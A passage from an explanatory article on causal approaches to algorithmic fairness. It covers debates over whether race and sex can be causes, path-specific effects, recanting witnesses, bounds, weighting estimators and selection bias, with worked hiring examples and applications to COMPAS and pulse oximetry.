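2. This difference is well defined only if someone could, at least in principle, give the same person either treatment.
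3. Nobody can assign a person a different race or sex in the way that a doctor assigns a drug or a placebo.
4. Race and sex therefore have no well-defined effects, on predictions or on anything else.

Pearl rejects the claim that a cause must be something people can manipulate. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) cites his example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides although nobody can move it. For Pearl, a variable can be treated as a cause as long as a model specifies what would happen if it had another value.

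Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees that practical obstacles don't matter, since everyone understands what an experiment that makes people smoke would involve, even though ethics boards forbid it. Weinberger's test is whether the attribute could vary while the person's other characteristics stayed the same. If changing a woman's sex meant changing everything about her, nobody could distinguish harm caused by her sex from harm that merely tends to happen to women.

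There can also be too many possible ways to manipulate sex or race. Weinberger discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi, in which scientists alter a fetus's genes so that the child grows up as a member of another race. Someone rejected for a job last week probably wants to know how the employer would have treated her application, not what would have followed from that genetic change, since a whole life as a member of another race might never have led her to apply.

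A path-specific effect can require both kinds of change. The direct arrow requires a change when the employer reads the application, whereas the pathway through career breaks requires one years earlier. A graph with a single variable A does not show this difference.

### Features that make up the category

According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, the main problem is the arrows from sex to other variables in a causal diagram, not the difficulty of changing someone's sex. An arrow from sex to department choice implies that the two are separate and that one causes the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex partly constitute it, meaning that they help make it the social category it is. In the same way, hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule and do not cause it.

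Their argument starts from modularity, the assumption that each mechanism in a causal graph could change while the others stayed the same. Without modularity, an analyst could not change sex along one pathway and keep it fixed along another. But sex as a social category consists partly of shared practices and expectations, such as the idea that mathematics is for men. Changing these would change the category, which might then affect everything else differently. If so, the direct and indirect effects in the graph are not separate.

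Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate their objection to modularity. Suppose a causal graph has one arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and another from being Catholic to believing in papal infallibility. Modularity implies that if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, being Catholic would still mean the same thing and have the same other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one person can skip Mass and remain Catholic, but they deny that the category would stay the same if everyone did so.

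At Berkeley, the direct effect of sex compares men and women while keeping their pattern of department choices the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that we can learn much about the actual committees from this comparison. If as many women as men chose mathematics, it would no longer be a male subject, and being a woman would mean something different to the people judging applications.

They add that the indirect pathways make the direct one discriminatory. If an admissions officer rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, this would be irrational and unkind, but it would not resemble sex discrimination. It would come closer if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics.

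The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) relates this objection to Pearl's use of the *Carson* opinion. The critics argue that imagining a different race while "everything else" stays the same reduces race to skin colour.

The objection applies most clearly to predictions about changing society as a whole. To define the unfair effect for one applicant, the analyst imagines that only this person is different and that society is otherwise unchanged, so people still see mathematics as a male subject. An average over applicants combines many such changes, each made separately. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that we study individual cases to learn how the categories work in general. Even for one applicant, the analyst must distinguish what the applicant's sex caused from what is part of it.

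They propose replacing causal graphs with diagrams of what makes up a category such as sex or race. These diagrams would help people ask how the category's meaning would change if its parts changed. They do not explain how to calculate an effect from such a diagram, so an auditor could not yet use one to measure unfair influence on a classifier's predictions.

### Assumptions behind the counterfactual

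In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that researchers leave important social assumptions unstated. They ask whether a university would have admitted Nora, a rejected applicant, if she had not been Latina. To answer, a researcher must decide what makes someone Latina and which imagined version of Nora to consider.

Kasirzadeh and Smart compare three views of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, so there is no race to change in a counterfactual. Constructivists hold that history and power relations produced racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart think that race in this sense arguably cannot vary separately from the fight against injustice that gives the concept its purpose. A counterfactual could change race if it were a biological trait, but they reject that view as scientifically outdated. Their conclusion depends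 heavily on their claim about constructivism, which Weinberger and others dispute.

Philosophers often evaluate a counterfactual by considering the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. If Nora had belonged to another group, one researcher might imagine her with the same school and grades, and another might imagine her with the schooling she would probably have had as a member of that group. Pearl answers that people share a mental model of how the world works, so they can agree on what counts as similar. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different positions and may have different models of it.

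In Kusner and colleagues' law school model, a student's grades and test scores change with their race, so it is not quite right to describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race and keeping everything else the same. But researchers still have to justify their assumptions about which features depend on race.

Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten kinds of assumption that researchers who use counterfactuals should state, but they do not call for a ban on counterfactuals. The list includes whom the researchers consulted about the meaning of race and whether their conception of it could cause harm. A path-specific analysis already makes some of these assumptions explicit, because the graph and the set π record what changes and what stays fixed, but it does not specify what the variable A stands for.

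### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study how a decision-maker's perception of a person's race or sex affects the decision, so they don't need to change the trait itself. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, says that the treatment naturally begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. A job applicant's education and career breaks come before that moment, so the hiring employer's perception cannot have affected them.

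Résumé experiments follow this approach. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known one by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Improving a résumé also increased callbacks more when the name sounded white. The experimenters left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately common among African Americans, because survey respondents did not perceive them as African American names.

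The equivalent for a classifier is the test described earlier that changes only the recorded attribute, so it leaves out the pathway through career breaks. Weinberger points out that an employer's present perception of an applicant's race does not explain why she has her current qualifications. How her teachers and former employers perceived her race might explain it, but those earlier perceptions would be separate variables.

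Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that even the direct effect is hard to isolate. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where a woman's warts and pointed hat change the meaning of everything else observers see her do. If she has them when she moves her lips and waves a stick, observers see a witch casting a spell. Otherwise, they see a woman talking to herself.

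Prosecutors may interpret the same criminal record differently depending on the person's race. If they know that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, having no previous arrests is better than they would expect for a Black person but about what they would expect for a white person. Two people given identical records therefore still differ in how those records compare with what prosecutors expect.

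Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when their alleged offences and arrest histories were similar, and concluded that perceived race had a limited effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that equal charging rates show fair treatment only if prosecutors ought to treat equal records alike, whatever those records imply about each person, and the data cannot establish that moral assumption.

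With a classifier, an auditor can avoid part of this problem by changing the entry for race while keeping the number of arrests the same. But the classifier may have learned from past decisions to weight arrests differently for Black and white people, and the auditor still has to judge whether that is fair.

### Changing the signals of race

Weinberger defends résumé experiments slightly differently, by treating names as signals of race. The experimenter changes the name to one the applicant might have had if she had been of another race, while her actual race stays the same. The same operation defines a natural indirect effect, with the name as the mediator.

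Weinberger holds that race can be socially constructed and still be distinct from its signals. By analogy, people pay more for an authentic painting than for a nearly identical forgery because of how society values art. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but an experimenter could list an original as a forgery and measure how much less buyers offered.

This account also covers studies that do not change names. Grogger and Ridgeway compared police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity during the day would suggest that officers use race when they can see it.

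The approach becomes less clear when a person's behaviour also carries signals. A theatre production recreated the first US presidential debate of 2016 with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump. The actors copied the candidates' words and gestures, and many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the original. Viewers of the real debate may still have been biased, because people may interpret the same smile differently on a man and a woman. A fairer test might change the gestures too, but it is hard to say where such changes should stop. Weinberger concludes that when the list of signals is open-ended, the claim that sex or race caused the treatment has no clear causal meaning.

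Signal manipulation therefore works best for measuring the direct effect, in narrow settings such as a written application. Weinberger sets aside discrimination through indirect proxies such as postcodes, and concedes that the method cannot separate race from class. Leaving out proxies is a serious gap for auditing classifiers, which often receive postcodes but not race.

Weinberger still thinks the law needs causal claims. The law usually lets an employer reject someone out of simple dislike. To protect people from racial discrimination, a court has to tell a rejection based on race from one based on dislike, and it cannot do so if changing a person's race means changing everything about them.

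### Changing a mediator instead

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, consider intervening on a variable that policy could change, such as socioeconomic status. They ask how much of the difference between racial groups would remain if the groups had the same distribution of that variable.

For the employer who considers degrees, giving women degrees at the same rate as men would shrink the gap in hiring rates from 26 points to 24. This calculation covers pathways through mediators that someone could change, and it requires no one to change sex. It does not show whether sex caused the difference in degrees or what causes the remaining 24 points.

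In their *Rejoinder* (2014), VanderWeele and Robinson stress that the interpretation of the remaining gap depends on whether the analyst adjusts for socioeconomic status from early or late in life. For example, if discrimination at work lowers adult income, equalising adult incomes would remove some of the effects of that discrimination from the gap, whereas equalising childhood circumstances would not.

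### Dividing the attribute into components

Robins and Richardson suggest splitting a treatment into parts that act along different pathways. Suppose nicotine raises the risk of a heart attack only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances in smoke act only in other ways. Smokers receive both and non-smokers receive neither, but a nicotine-free cigarette would provide only the other substances. A trial of such cigarettes could measure the effect of smoking that bypasses blood pressure, without using a nested counterfactual.

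In the hiring example, one component might be the sex recorded on the application form. Another might be the social expectation that women will look after children, which leads them to take longer career breaks. Changing either component alone would raise the woman's score by as much as changing its matching pathway. A new parental leave policy might change the expectation without affecting what anyone writes on the form.

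Each component must act only along its own pathway. The recorded sex meets this condition because it affects only the classifier's calculation, but the expectation about childcare may not, since it could also influence which qualifications women pursue. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies here, because the method assumes that the parts of a social category can change independently.

The fair and unfair pathways must also begin with different arrows from the attribute. In Chiappa and Gillam's graph for the Adult data, all the unfair indirect pathways begin with the arrow from sex to marital status, so one component of sex can cover them all. But dividing sex into components would not help an analyst who objected to the direct influence of marital status on income and accepted its influence through working hours, because both pathways begin with that same arrow.

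VanderWeele and Robinson also offer a stronger interpretation, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin colour and other physical traits, parents' physical traits, genetic background and cultural context. This interpretation requires that each of these could be changed, at least hypothetically, and that confounding is adequately controlled. Because they are all changed together, the interpretation fits a total effect better than an effect along one pathway.

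### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may be partly made up of features such as names and education, but argue that it can still be a cause. They describe a bird that pecks at anything red. A crimson object is red, but its redness does not cause it to be crimson, so the two do not belong in the same causal graph. One graph can show that redness causes pecking, and a more detailed one can show that each shade of red causes pecking.

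Changing a person's race means changing the features that constitute it. The effect of race is clear only if different ways of making this change have roughly the same effect. Replacing the name Greg with Jamal on a résumé changes the applicant's likely race, and so does replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, but employers might respond differently to the two changes. Whether the effects are similar enough is largely an empirical question.

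Mossé and colleagues think Greiner and Rubin only move the problem from race to perceptions of race, which are as entangled with perceptions of names and education as race is with names and education. They also argue, against Weinberger, that treating all these features as signals leaves little in the category of race except appearance and ancestry.

Their own approach allows for effects of race on outcomes outside the category, such as getting an interview, but it removes any pathway from race through one of the category's own parts. If department choice is part of what sex is, the graph of sex and admission has no separate pathway through department. The analyst then has to decide whether to change department along with sex.

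The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which an employer had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects the assumption that measuring an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. Leavitt studies how a decision-maker responds to two different people, so no one's race has to change. One could compare a prosecutor's responses to a Black and a white person arrested in the same poor, largely Black neighbourhood, or to people arrested in places more typical for each group. Leavitt argues that both comparisons measure effects of race, because racial categories rest on actual or presumed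 descent, and a white person arrested in an unexpected place is still white.

The estimated effect of ethnicity can depend on whether other traits are held equal or allowed to vary with it. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates. There was no detectable preference when the candidates' other traits were held equal, but the preference was positive and statistically distinguishable from zero when those traits varied with ethnicity.

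Analysts can also hold some traits equal and let others vary, which resembles choosing pathways. For the employer who considers degrees, holding the share of degrees at men's level gives the direct effect calculated earlier, and letting it vary with sex gives the total effect. But Leavitt's comparison does not require sex to have caused the difference in degrees. If all traits vary as they do among real applicants, the effect for a classifier is the gap between the groups' average predictions, including any part due to confounding.

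## When can data determine the effect?

Even if sex counts as a cause, nobody can observe the same applicant both as a woman and as a man. In the hiring example, invented equations gave the career breaks and strengths each applicant would have had as the other sex. Real datasets contain no such equations and record each applicant's features only under their actual sex. An effect is identifiable if the data and the stated causal assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. More records make the estimate of an identifiable effect more precise, but they cannot determine the value of an effect that is not identifiable.

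### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues found a test that uses only the causal graph. The analyst looks for a variable R, somewhere between the attribute and the outcome, that meets three conditions:

- A chosen pathway runs from the attribute to R.
- A chosen pathway continues from R to the outcome.
- Another pathway from R to the outcome is not among the chosen ones.

They call R a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story, because R must respond to the attribute's new value on one route and to the reference value on the other. In the AZT example, finding the drug's effect with antibiotic use unchanged would require knowing each patient's pneumonia status both with AZT, for the direct route from pneumonia to survival, and without AZT, for the route through antibiotics. Pneumonia is therefore a recanting witness, and the effect is not identifiable. The drug's effect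 with painkiller use unchanged is identifiable, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

Only routes that split after R cause this problem. In Chiappa and Gillam's graph for the Adult data, sex affects education directly, which they accept, and through marital status, which they do not. Education then depends on both values of sex, but it still has a single value, which is the same on every route that leaves it.

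If there is a witness, even every possible experiment on the variables in the graph cannot determine the effect. If there is no witness, and no hidden variable affects two or more variables in the graph, experiments can determine it, and so can ordinary records that include people with all the relevant combinations of values.

The second half of this result follows from the rules for moving blocked arrows described earlier. Without a witness, the analyst can move every block back to an arrow that leaves the attribute. The analyst then needs to know how each variable responds to only one setting of its direct causes. If there are no hidden common causes, these responses are independent, so the analyst can estimate each one separately and multiply the probabilities.

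### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Avin and colleagues proved the first half by constructing two models that predict the same result for every experiment but give different values for the effect. In a slightly simplified version, R records whether an applicant holds a certificate, and V, an entry in a professional register, copies R. A classifier hires anyone who has the certificate or the register entry. There are three equally common types of applicant, and the table shows whether each would hold the certificate.

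| Type | Model 1, as a woman | Model 1, as a man | Model 2, as a woman | Model 2, as a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |

In both models, two thirds of applicants would hold the certificate if they were women, and one third would if they were men. An experimenter who could assign applicants' sex would therefore see the same rates in both. Handing out certificates or editing the register would not distinguish the models either, because the register and the classifier work the same way in both.

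Suppose the analyst objects to the pathway from sex through the certificate and the register, but accepts the one that goes from the certificate directly to the classifier. With female as the reference value, the classifier receives the certificate the person would hold as a woman and the register entry they would have as a man. It hires them if they would hold the certificate as a woman or as a man, or both. In the first model that is true of everyone, so the probability of being hired is 1. In the second it is true only of types 1 and 2, so the probability is 2/3. If everyone were a woman, two thirds would be hired in both models, so the unfair effect is 33 percentage points in the first model and zero in the second.

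The analyst here knows the exact formulas for the classifier and the register but cannot determine the effect, because the data do not show how often the same person would hold the certificate only as a woman, only as a man, or in both cases.

The problem disappears if the classifier only adds up its inputs. The average of R + V, with the female value of R and the male value of V, is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 in both models, because the average of a sum does not depend on whether the same people have both inputs. Avin and colleagues mention that an effect can be identifiable in linear models despite a witness. An auditor may therefore be able to determine the average effect on a classifier's score but not on its decision, because applying a threshold makes the result depend on who has both inputs.

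### What changes when the classifier is known

When the outcome is a recorded label, such as a committee's decision, a hidden variable can affect both the features and the outcome. For example, applicants who interview well may have had shorter career breaks and may also impress the committee. An analyst who saw only the records would attribute some of the effect of interviewing well to the shorter breaks.

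If a classifier receives no information about interviews, they can affect its predictions only through its recorded inputs. For an applicant with sex a, qualifications q, career break d and strength m, the prediction is h(a, q, d, m), whatever else is true of that person. Confounding between the features and the label therefore does not affect the calculation. It may have shaped the classifier during training, but the auditor is measuring how the finished classifier behaves. The auditor can also run the classifier on combinations of features that no real applicant has.

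The auditor can then estimate the direct effect without causal assumptions about the features. If female is the reference value, the women in the dataset already have the right career breaks and strengths, so the auditor can average their results from the simpler test that changes only recorded sex. For every other part of the effect, the auditor has to know which features people would have had, and knowing the classifier is not enough to determine this.

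In the hiring graph, the missing information is how often each combination of three values occurs: a person's qualifications Q, the career break D(1) they would take as a man, and the strength M(0) they would have as a woman. Two kinds of confounding can still prevent data from determining the effect.

The first possible confounding is between the attribute and the features. An auditor who uses men's career breaks to estimate the breaks women would take if they were men has to assume that men and women with the same qualifications do not differ in other ways that sex did not cause. The equivalent assumption for race is hard to defend. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that a child's race correlates from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. If the child's race did not cause these, they confound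 its effects, although someone who regards them as part of what race is would describe the problem differently.

The second is between features under different values of the attribute. An unrecorded illness might both lengthen a person's career break and reduce their strength. Records show how breaks and strength are related among men and among women, but no record pairs a person's break as a man with that same person's strength as a woman.

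Adding a classifier to the graph can also create witnesses, because every input has its own arrow to the prediction. Suppose career breaks reduce strength and the classifier uses both. Career breaks then affect the prediction directly and through strength. If an analyst objects to the direct route but accepts everything that passes through strength, the career break becomes a witness. The analyst could resolve this by treating both routes alike. The employer could also remove the direct route by retraining the classifier without the career break as an input, but the auditor would then be measuring a different classifier.

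These advantages depend on what the auditor can observe. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, note that auditors often see an algorithm's outputs but not its inputs or workings. An input missing from the auditor's records can confound the relationship between the recorded features and the prediction, just as a hidden variable can confound the relationship between features and a label.

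### The formula for the hiring graph

In the hiring graph, sex does not affect qualifications, and qualifications and sex both affect career breaks and strength. The direct arrow and the pathway through career breaks are unfair. There is no witness, because career breaks and strength each affect only the prediction. If there are also no hidden common causes, the average prediction after changing sex to male along the unfair pathways is

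Σ h(1, q, d, m) · P(q) · P(d | 1, q) · P(m | 0, q),

where the sum runs over all combinations of q, d and m. The term P(q) is the share of applicants with qualifications q. P(d | 1, q) is the share of men with those qualifications who took a career break of length d, and P(m | 0, q) is the share of women with those qualifications who have strength m. The average unfair effect is this sum minus the same sum with 0 in place of both 1s.

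For example, suppose that half the applicants are men and everyone has the same qualifications. Career breaks and strength each have only two values, and they are unrelated to each other within each sex.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Took a career break | 50% | 20% |
| Passed a strength test | 40% | 70% |

The classifier gives one point for being a man, one for passing the test and one for having no career break, and hires anyone with at least two points. A woman needs to pass the test and have no break, so the classifier hires 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of women. After the change along the unfair pathways, everyone gets the point for being a man and has a 20% chance of a career break, but still has a woman's 40% chance of passing the test. The classifier rejects only those who fail the test and have a career break, which is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. It hires the other 88%, so the unfair effect is 88 −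 20 = 68 percentage points.

### Estimating the effect by weighting

With many features, it is hard to estimate how often each combination occurs. Chikahara and colleagues instead use an estimator by Huber that takes a weighted average of the classifier's predictions for real applicants.

The estimate for the reference case, in which everyone is a woman, uses only the women's predictions and weights each one by 1/P(0 | q), where P(0 | q) is the probability that an applicant with qualifications q is a woman. If women make up a quarter of the applicants with certain qualifications, each woman's prediction counts four times, so that together the women represent everyone with those qualifications.

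For the changed case, they use only the men's predictions. Men already have the right values for recorded sex and career breaks, but their strength is wrong, because it should follow the pattern among women. The weight for each man is

w' = [P(1 | q, d) · P(0 | q, d, m)] / [P(1 | q) · P(0 | q, d) · P(1 | q, d, m)].

The formula is easier to follow in three parts:

- **1 / P(1 | q)** makes the men represent all applicants with the same qualifications.
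- **P(0 | q, d, m) / P(1 | q, d, m)** is the odds that someone with these qualifications, this career break and this strength is a woman. It gives more weight to men whose features are common among women.
- **P(1 | q, d) / P(0 | q, d)** cancels the part of those odds that comes from qualifications and career breaks, so that only strength affects the adjustment.

By Bayes' theorem, the last two parts together equal P(m | 0, q, d) / P(m | 1, q, d). Among people with the same qualifications and career-break status as the man, this is the share of women with his level of strength divided by the share of men with it. In the example, a man who passed the strength test has a weight of 2 × 0.4/0.7 = 1.14, and a man who failed it has a weight of 2 × 0.6/0.3 = 4. Out of 1,000 applicants, the classifier hires the 350 men who passed and the 120 men who failed but had no career break. The weighted total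 is 350 × 1.14 + 120 × 4 = 880, or 88% of 1,000, as before.

The only probabilities the analyst has to estimate are those of a person's sex given their features, which a standard statistical model can provide. But a few people can dominate the result. If only 1% of men failed the strength test, each of them would have a weight of 120. If none did, the weighted average would include nobody to represent the women who failed. The sum over combinations avoids this problem when the classifier is known, because the auditor can run it on an invented man who failed the test.

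The weights use P(m | 0, q, d) where the sum uses P(m | 0, q). The two are equal in the hiring graph because career breaks and strength are unrelated among women with the same qualifications. If career breaks reduce strength, the weights still produce a number, but it also includes the influence of sex that passes through career breaks and then strength. Chikahara and colleagues deliberately use weights of this form for the Adult data, where they object to every pathway through marital status. An auditor who overlooked the arrow from career breaks to strength would include the pathway through both by mistake.

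### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When an effect is not identifiable, the data may still rule out many values. Suppose that a hidden illness could affect both career breaks and strength in the example above. The auditor knows that 60% of applicants would fail the strength test as women and that 20% would take a career break as men, but no longer knows how many would do both. That share could be anywhere from zero to 20%, so the classifier would hire between 80% and 100% after the change, and the unfair effect is between 60 and 80 points.

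If two events have probabilities p and r, the probability that both occur is at least p + r − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and r. Chikahara and colleagues apply bounds of this kind, from Miles and colleagues, to a graph with a hidden confounder. For each value m of a mediator, they take p to be the probability that the mediator would equal m if the attribute had its reference value, and r to be the probability of a positive prediction if the attribute changed and the mediator were m. They then add up the lower limits and the upper limits separately over all values of m.

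The same rule applies to the certificate example, where two thirds of people would hold a certificate if they were women and one third would if they were men. The share who would hold one in at least one of these cases is therefore between 2/3 and 1. It is 2/3 in one of the proof's models and 1 in the other.

A sensitivity analysis instead varies the unknown quantity and reports how the conclusion changes. In the hiring example, the unfair effect is 80 points minus the overlap, which is the percentage of applicants who would both fail the test as women and take a break as men. The effect exceeds 50 points for every possible overlap, but it exceeds 65 points only if the overlap is below 15%. The auditor can then argue about whether an overlap of 15% or more is plausible, given that it would be 12% if the two outcomes were unrelated.

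The auditor can vary the other kind of confounding in the same way. Among actual men, 20% took a career break. If 30% of all applicants would take one as men, and there were no other hidden common cause, the effect would fall from 68 to 62 points.

Deriving bounds by hand becomes impractical with several mediators and hidden variables. Rho and colleagues instead use a computer to sample possible models. They replace each hidden common cause with a variable that has a limited number of categories, and prove that this loses no generality as long as the recorded variables are categorical. For four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 categories are enough. Their algorithm repeatedly draws hidden variables and structural equations that fit the data, and calculates the effect in each model.

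The method was applied to the COMPAS risk scores, with age as the sensitive attribute. In the middle 95% of the sampled models, being over 30 instead of under 30 raised the probability of a score above 5 by between 5 and 24 percentage points through prior offences. The effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. The interval is narrower than a worst-case bound because it leaves out the most extreme 5% of the models, and it depends partly on which models the algorithm was more likely to draw.

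### Proxies for a hidden variable

Sometimes researchers could identify an effect if they had measured one more variable. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) studies how placing American students on a college preparatory track affects their adult wages through their test scores. The track may also change traits such as self-discipline, which affect both test scores and wages. For the effect that runs only from track to scores to wages, these traits keep their reference value everywhere, so they are not a witness. But nobody measured them directly, so researchers can't use the usual formula.

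The method uses two sets of proxies for the missing variable, self-discipline. One set contains lateness, absences and time spent on homework, and the other contains school suspensions, fights and arrests. Neither set measures self-discipline well. In simulations, simply substituting the proxies for self-discipline produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 21% to 34% of the time, compared with 92% to 93% for Wu and colleagues' method.

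Their method uses a function of the second set of proxies that has the same average as the outcome at every level of the hidden trait. They cannot check this directly because the trait is hidden, so they choose a function that matches the outcome on average among people with the same values of the first set. If the first set varies enough with the trait, this function also matches the outcome on average at each level of the trait. A second function of the same kind then extends the result from students on one track to students on the other.

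Wu and colleagues estimate that the college preparatory track raises hourly wages through test scores by $3.18 (95% confidence interval $1.17 to $5.20) when everything else is held as it would be on that track. When everything else is held as it would be on the general track, the estimate is −$3.47. They suggest that higher scores may not raise wages without matching changes in other traits.

Both figures depend on the proxies meeting strict conditions. The first set must not affect test scores or wages except through the hidden traits, but time spent on homework probably improves test scores directly. The track must not affect the second set except through those traits. The method also doesn't help when there is a true recanting witness, because the effect would remain unidentifiable even with perfect measurements.

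### Recanting twins

For a true witness, researchers can instead study a different effect that the data can determine. In 2023, Díaz proposed replacing the witness on one of the two routes with a "recanting twin", whose value is drawn at random from the values that similar people would have. The analyst then no longer needs to know how one person's two values are related.

In the certificate example, suppose the direct route uses a twin's certificate and the register uses the person's own. The classifier then hires if either the person or the twin holds the certificate. If both have female values, the probability that neither holds it is 1/3 × 1/3, so the classifier hires 8/9 of people. If the register switches to the person's male value, that probability becomes 1/3 × 2/3, and the classifier hires 7/9. The twin effect is therefore −11 percentage points in both models, whereas the original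 path-specific effect was +33 points in the first model and zero in the second.

Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, investigated how often such disagreements occur. The two effects have compatible signs if the pathway never helps some people while harming others. They are equal if the outcome adds the contributions of the two routes, as a linear score does. When neither condition held, simulations in 320 settings produced opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the type of model. Disagreement was more common when people with a high value of the witness under one treatment tended to have a low value under the other, as in the first model above, but the data cannot determine whether this is so.

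For yes-or-no outcomes, Le and colleagues also derive limits on how far the two effects can differ, which researchers can calculate from data. If the limits are wide, combining the two routes may be more useful. In the example, the combined effect along both routes through the certificate is identifiable, and it is a fall in the share hired from 2/3 to 1/3. This combined effect doesn't separate the route the analyst accepts from the one they do not, but it still concerns the same individuals.

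### Who gets into the dataset

Sex at birth is close to random in the whole population, so it is a little like a treatment in a randomised trial, but few datasets cover the whole population. Suppose that half of women and half of men are highly able, and that sex has no effect on ability. If all the men apply for a job but only the highly able women do, then all of the female applicants and half of the male applicants are highly able. An analyst who treated the applicants as a randomised trial would conclude that being a woman raises a person's chance of being highly able by 50 percentage points.

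Fawkes and colleagues argue that this problem affects most uses of causal models in fairness research. Their main example is the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used. A model with independent noise implies that the male applicants, if they had been born female, would have had the same distribution of grades as the actual female applicants. It also implies that they would have gone to college and applied to law school, though in the 1950s many of them would not have had the opportunity.

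The error can also be unfair to particular people. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a student who has only half as much study time as other students because of a disability, but still gets good enough grades to apply. Without the disability, this student would probably have been an outstanding applicant. The model instead compares them with an average applicant without the disability, because it does not account for how much harder it was for them to get into the dataset.

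Fawkes and colleagues show that for some datasets, no model of this kind gives the right counterfactuals. One is Adult, which comes from census records and includes everyone who satisfies certain rules, such as working at least some hours and earning more than $100 a year. Women are about 0.48 times as likely as men to be included. For the usual model to be correct, each woman's chance of inclusion would have to be 0.48 times what it would be if she were a man. But a woman who satisfies the rules is certain to be included, so her chance as a man would have to be about 2.1, and a probability can't be greater than 1.

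Nabi and Shpitser, and Chiappa and Gillam, therefore estimated path-specific effects from the Adult data without the usual guarantee of identifiability. Chikahara and colleagues relied on the same kind of assumption in their estimates for the same data. The estimates may still be close to the truth, but a larger sample selected in the same way would not correct any that are wrong. A random sample of the whole population would avoid the problem, and so would an audit limited to changing the recorded sex of women already in the data.

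### When the graph is wrong

All these methods take a causal graph as given. Data can contradict a graph but rarely confirm one. The hiring graph implies that career breaks and strength are unrelated among people of the same sex with the same qualifications. If the records show a relationship, the graph is missing an arrow or a hidden common cause. If they show none, the graph may be right, or two missing influences may cancel each other out.

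Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph can determine the effect before anyone calculates it. Rho and colleagues used an algorithm to search for graphs that matched the COMPAS data, then removed those that conflicted with their background knowledge. The graph they kept has no directed path from race to the risk score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are exactly zero. They attribute the gap in risk scores between African-American defendants and others to hidden common causes of race and the score, which raise the probability of a high score by 23 to 28 percentage points.

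Plečko and Bareinboim's graph did include those arrows, and their COMPAS analysis found both a direct effect of race and an effect through offence records. The two analyses share an author, Bareinboim, but define race and high risk differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the zeros in the later analysis come from its graph, so they do not show that COMPAS is unaffected by race or by things that race affects.

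Rho and colleagues' method can sample models from several candidate graphs and combine the results, so the interval could reflect uncertainty about the arrows. For COMPAS, only one candidate graph remained for each attribute, so their intervals allow for hidden confounding within that graph but not for the possibility that the graph is wrong.

### Pulse oximeters in intensive care

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. It tends to overestimate oxygen in people with dark skin, so a dangerously low level can go unnoticed. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, asked whether this error affects which patients doctors put on a ventilator, and for how long. They analysed two large American collections of intensive care records, MIMIC-IV and eICU.

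Their graph has two groups of mediators between race and ventilation. One contains measurements taken after admission, and the other contains oxygen readings from the oximeter and from blood samples, along with the difference between them. The first group affects both the oxygen readings and the doctors' decisions. It is not a recanting witness, because the comparison uses the values it would have for a Black patient on both routes. Only the arrow from race to the oxygen readings changes. The average outcome with oxygen readings as they would be for a white patient is

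Σ E[Y | Black, w, v, z] · P(v | white, w, z) · P(w | Black, z) · P(z),

where z is information from before admission, w is the other measurements and v is the oxygen readings. The effect of race through the readings is the average outcome for Black patients, adjusted for z, minus this sum.

The formula has the same structure as the one for hiring, but the first term describes what doctors did, so the researchers had to estimate it. They combined regression models with weights in a "doubly robust" estimator. Its error depends on the product of the two approaches' errors, so it is small if either is accurate. They also divided the weights by their average to reduce the influence of patients with very large weights.

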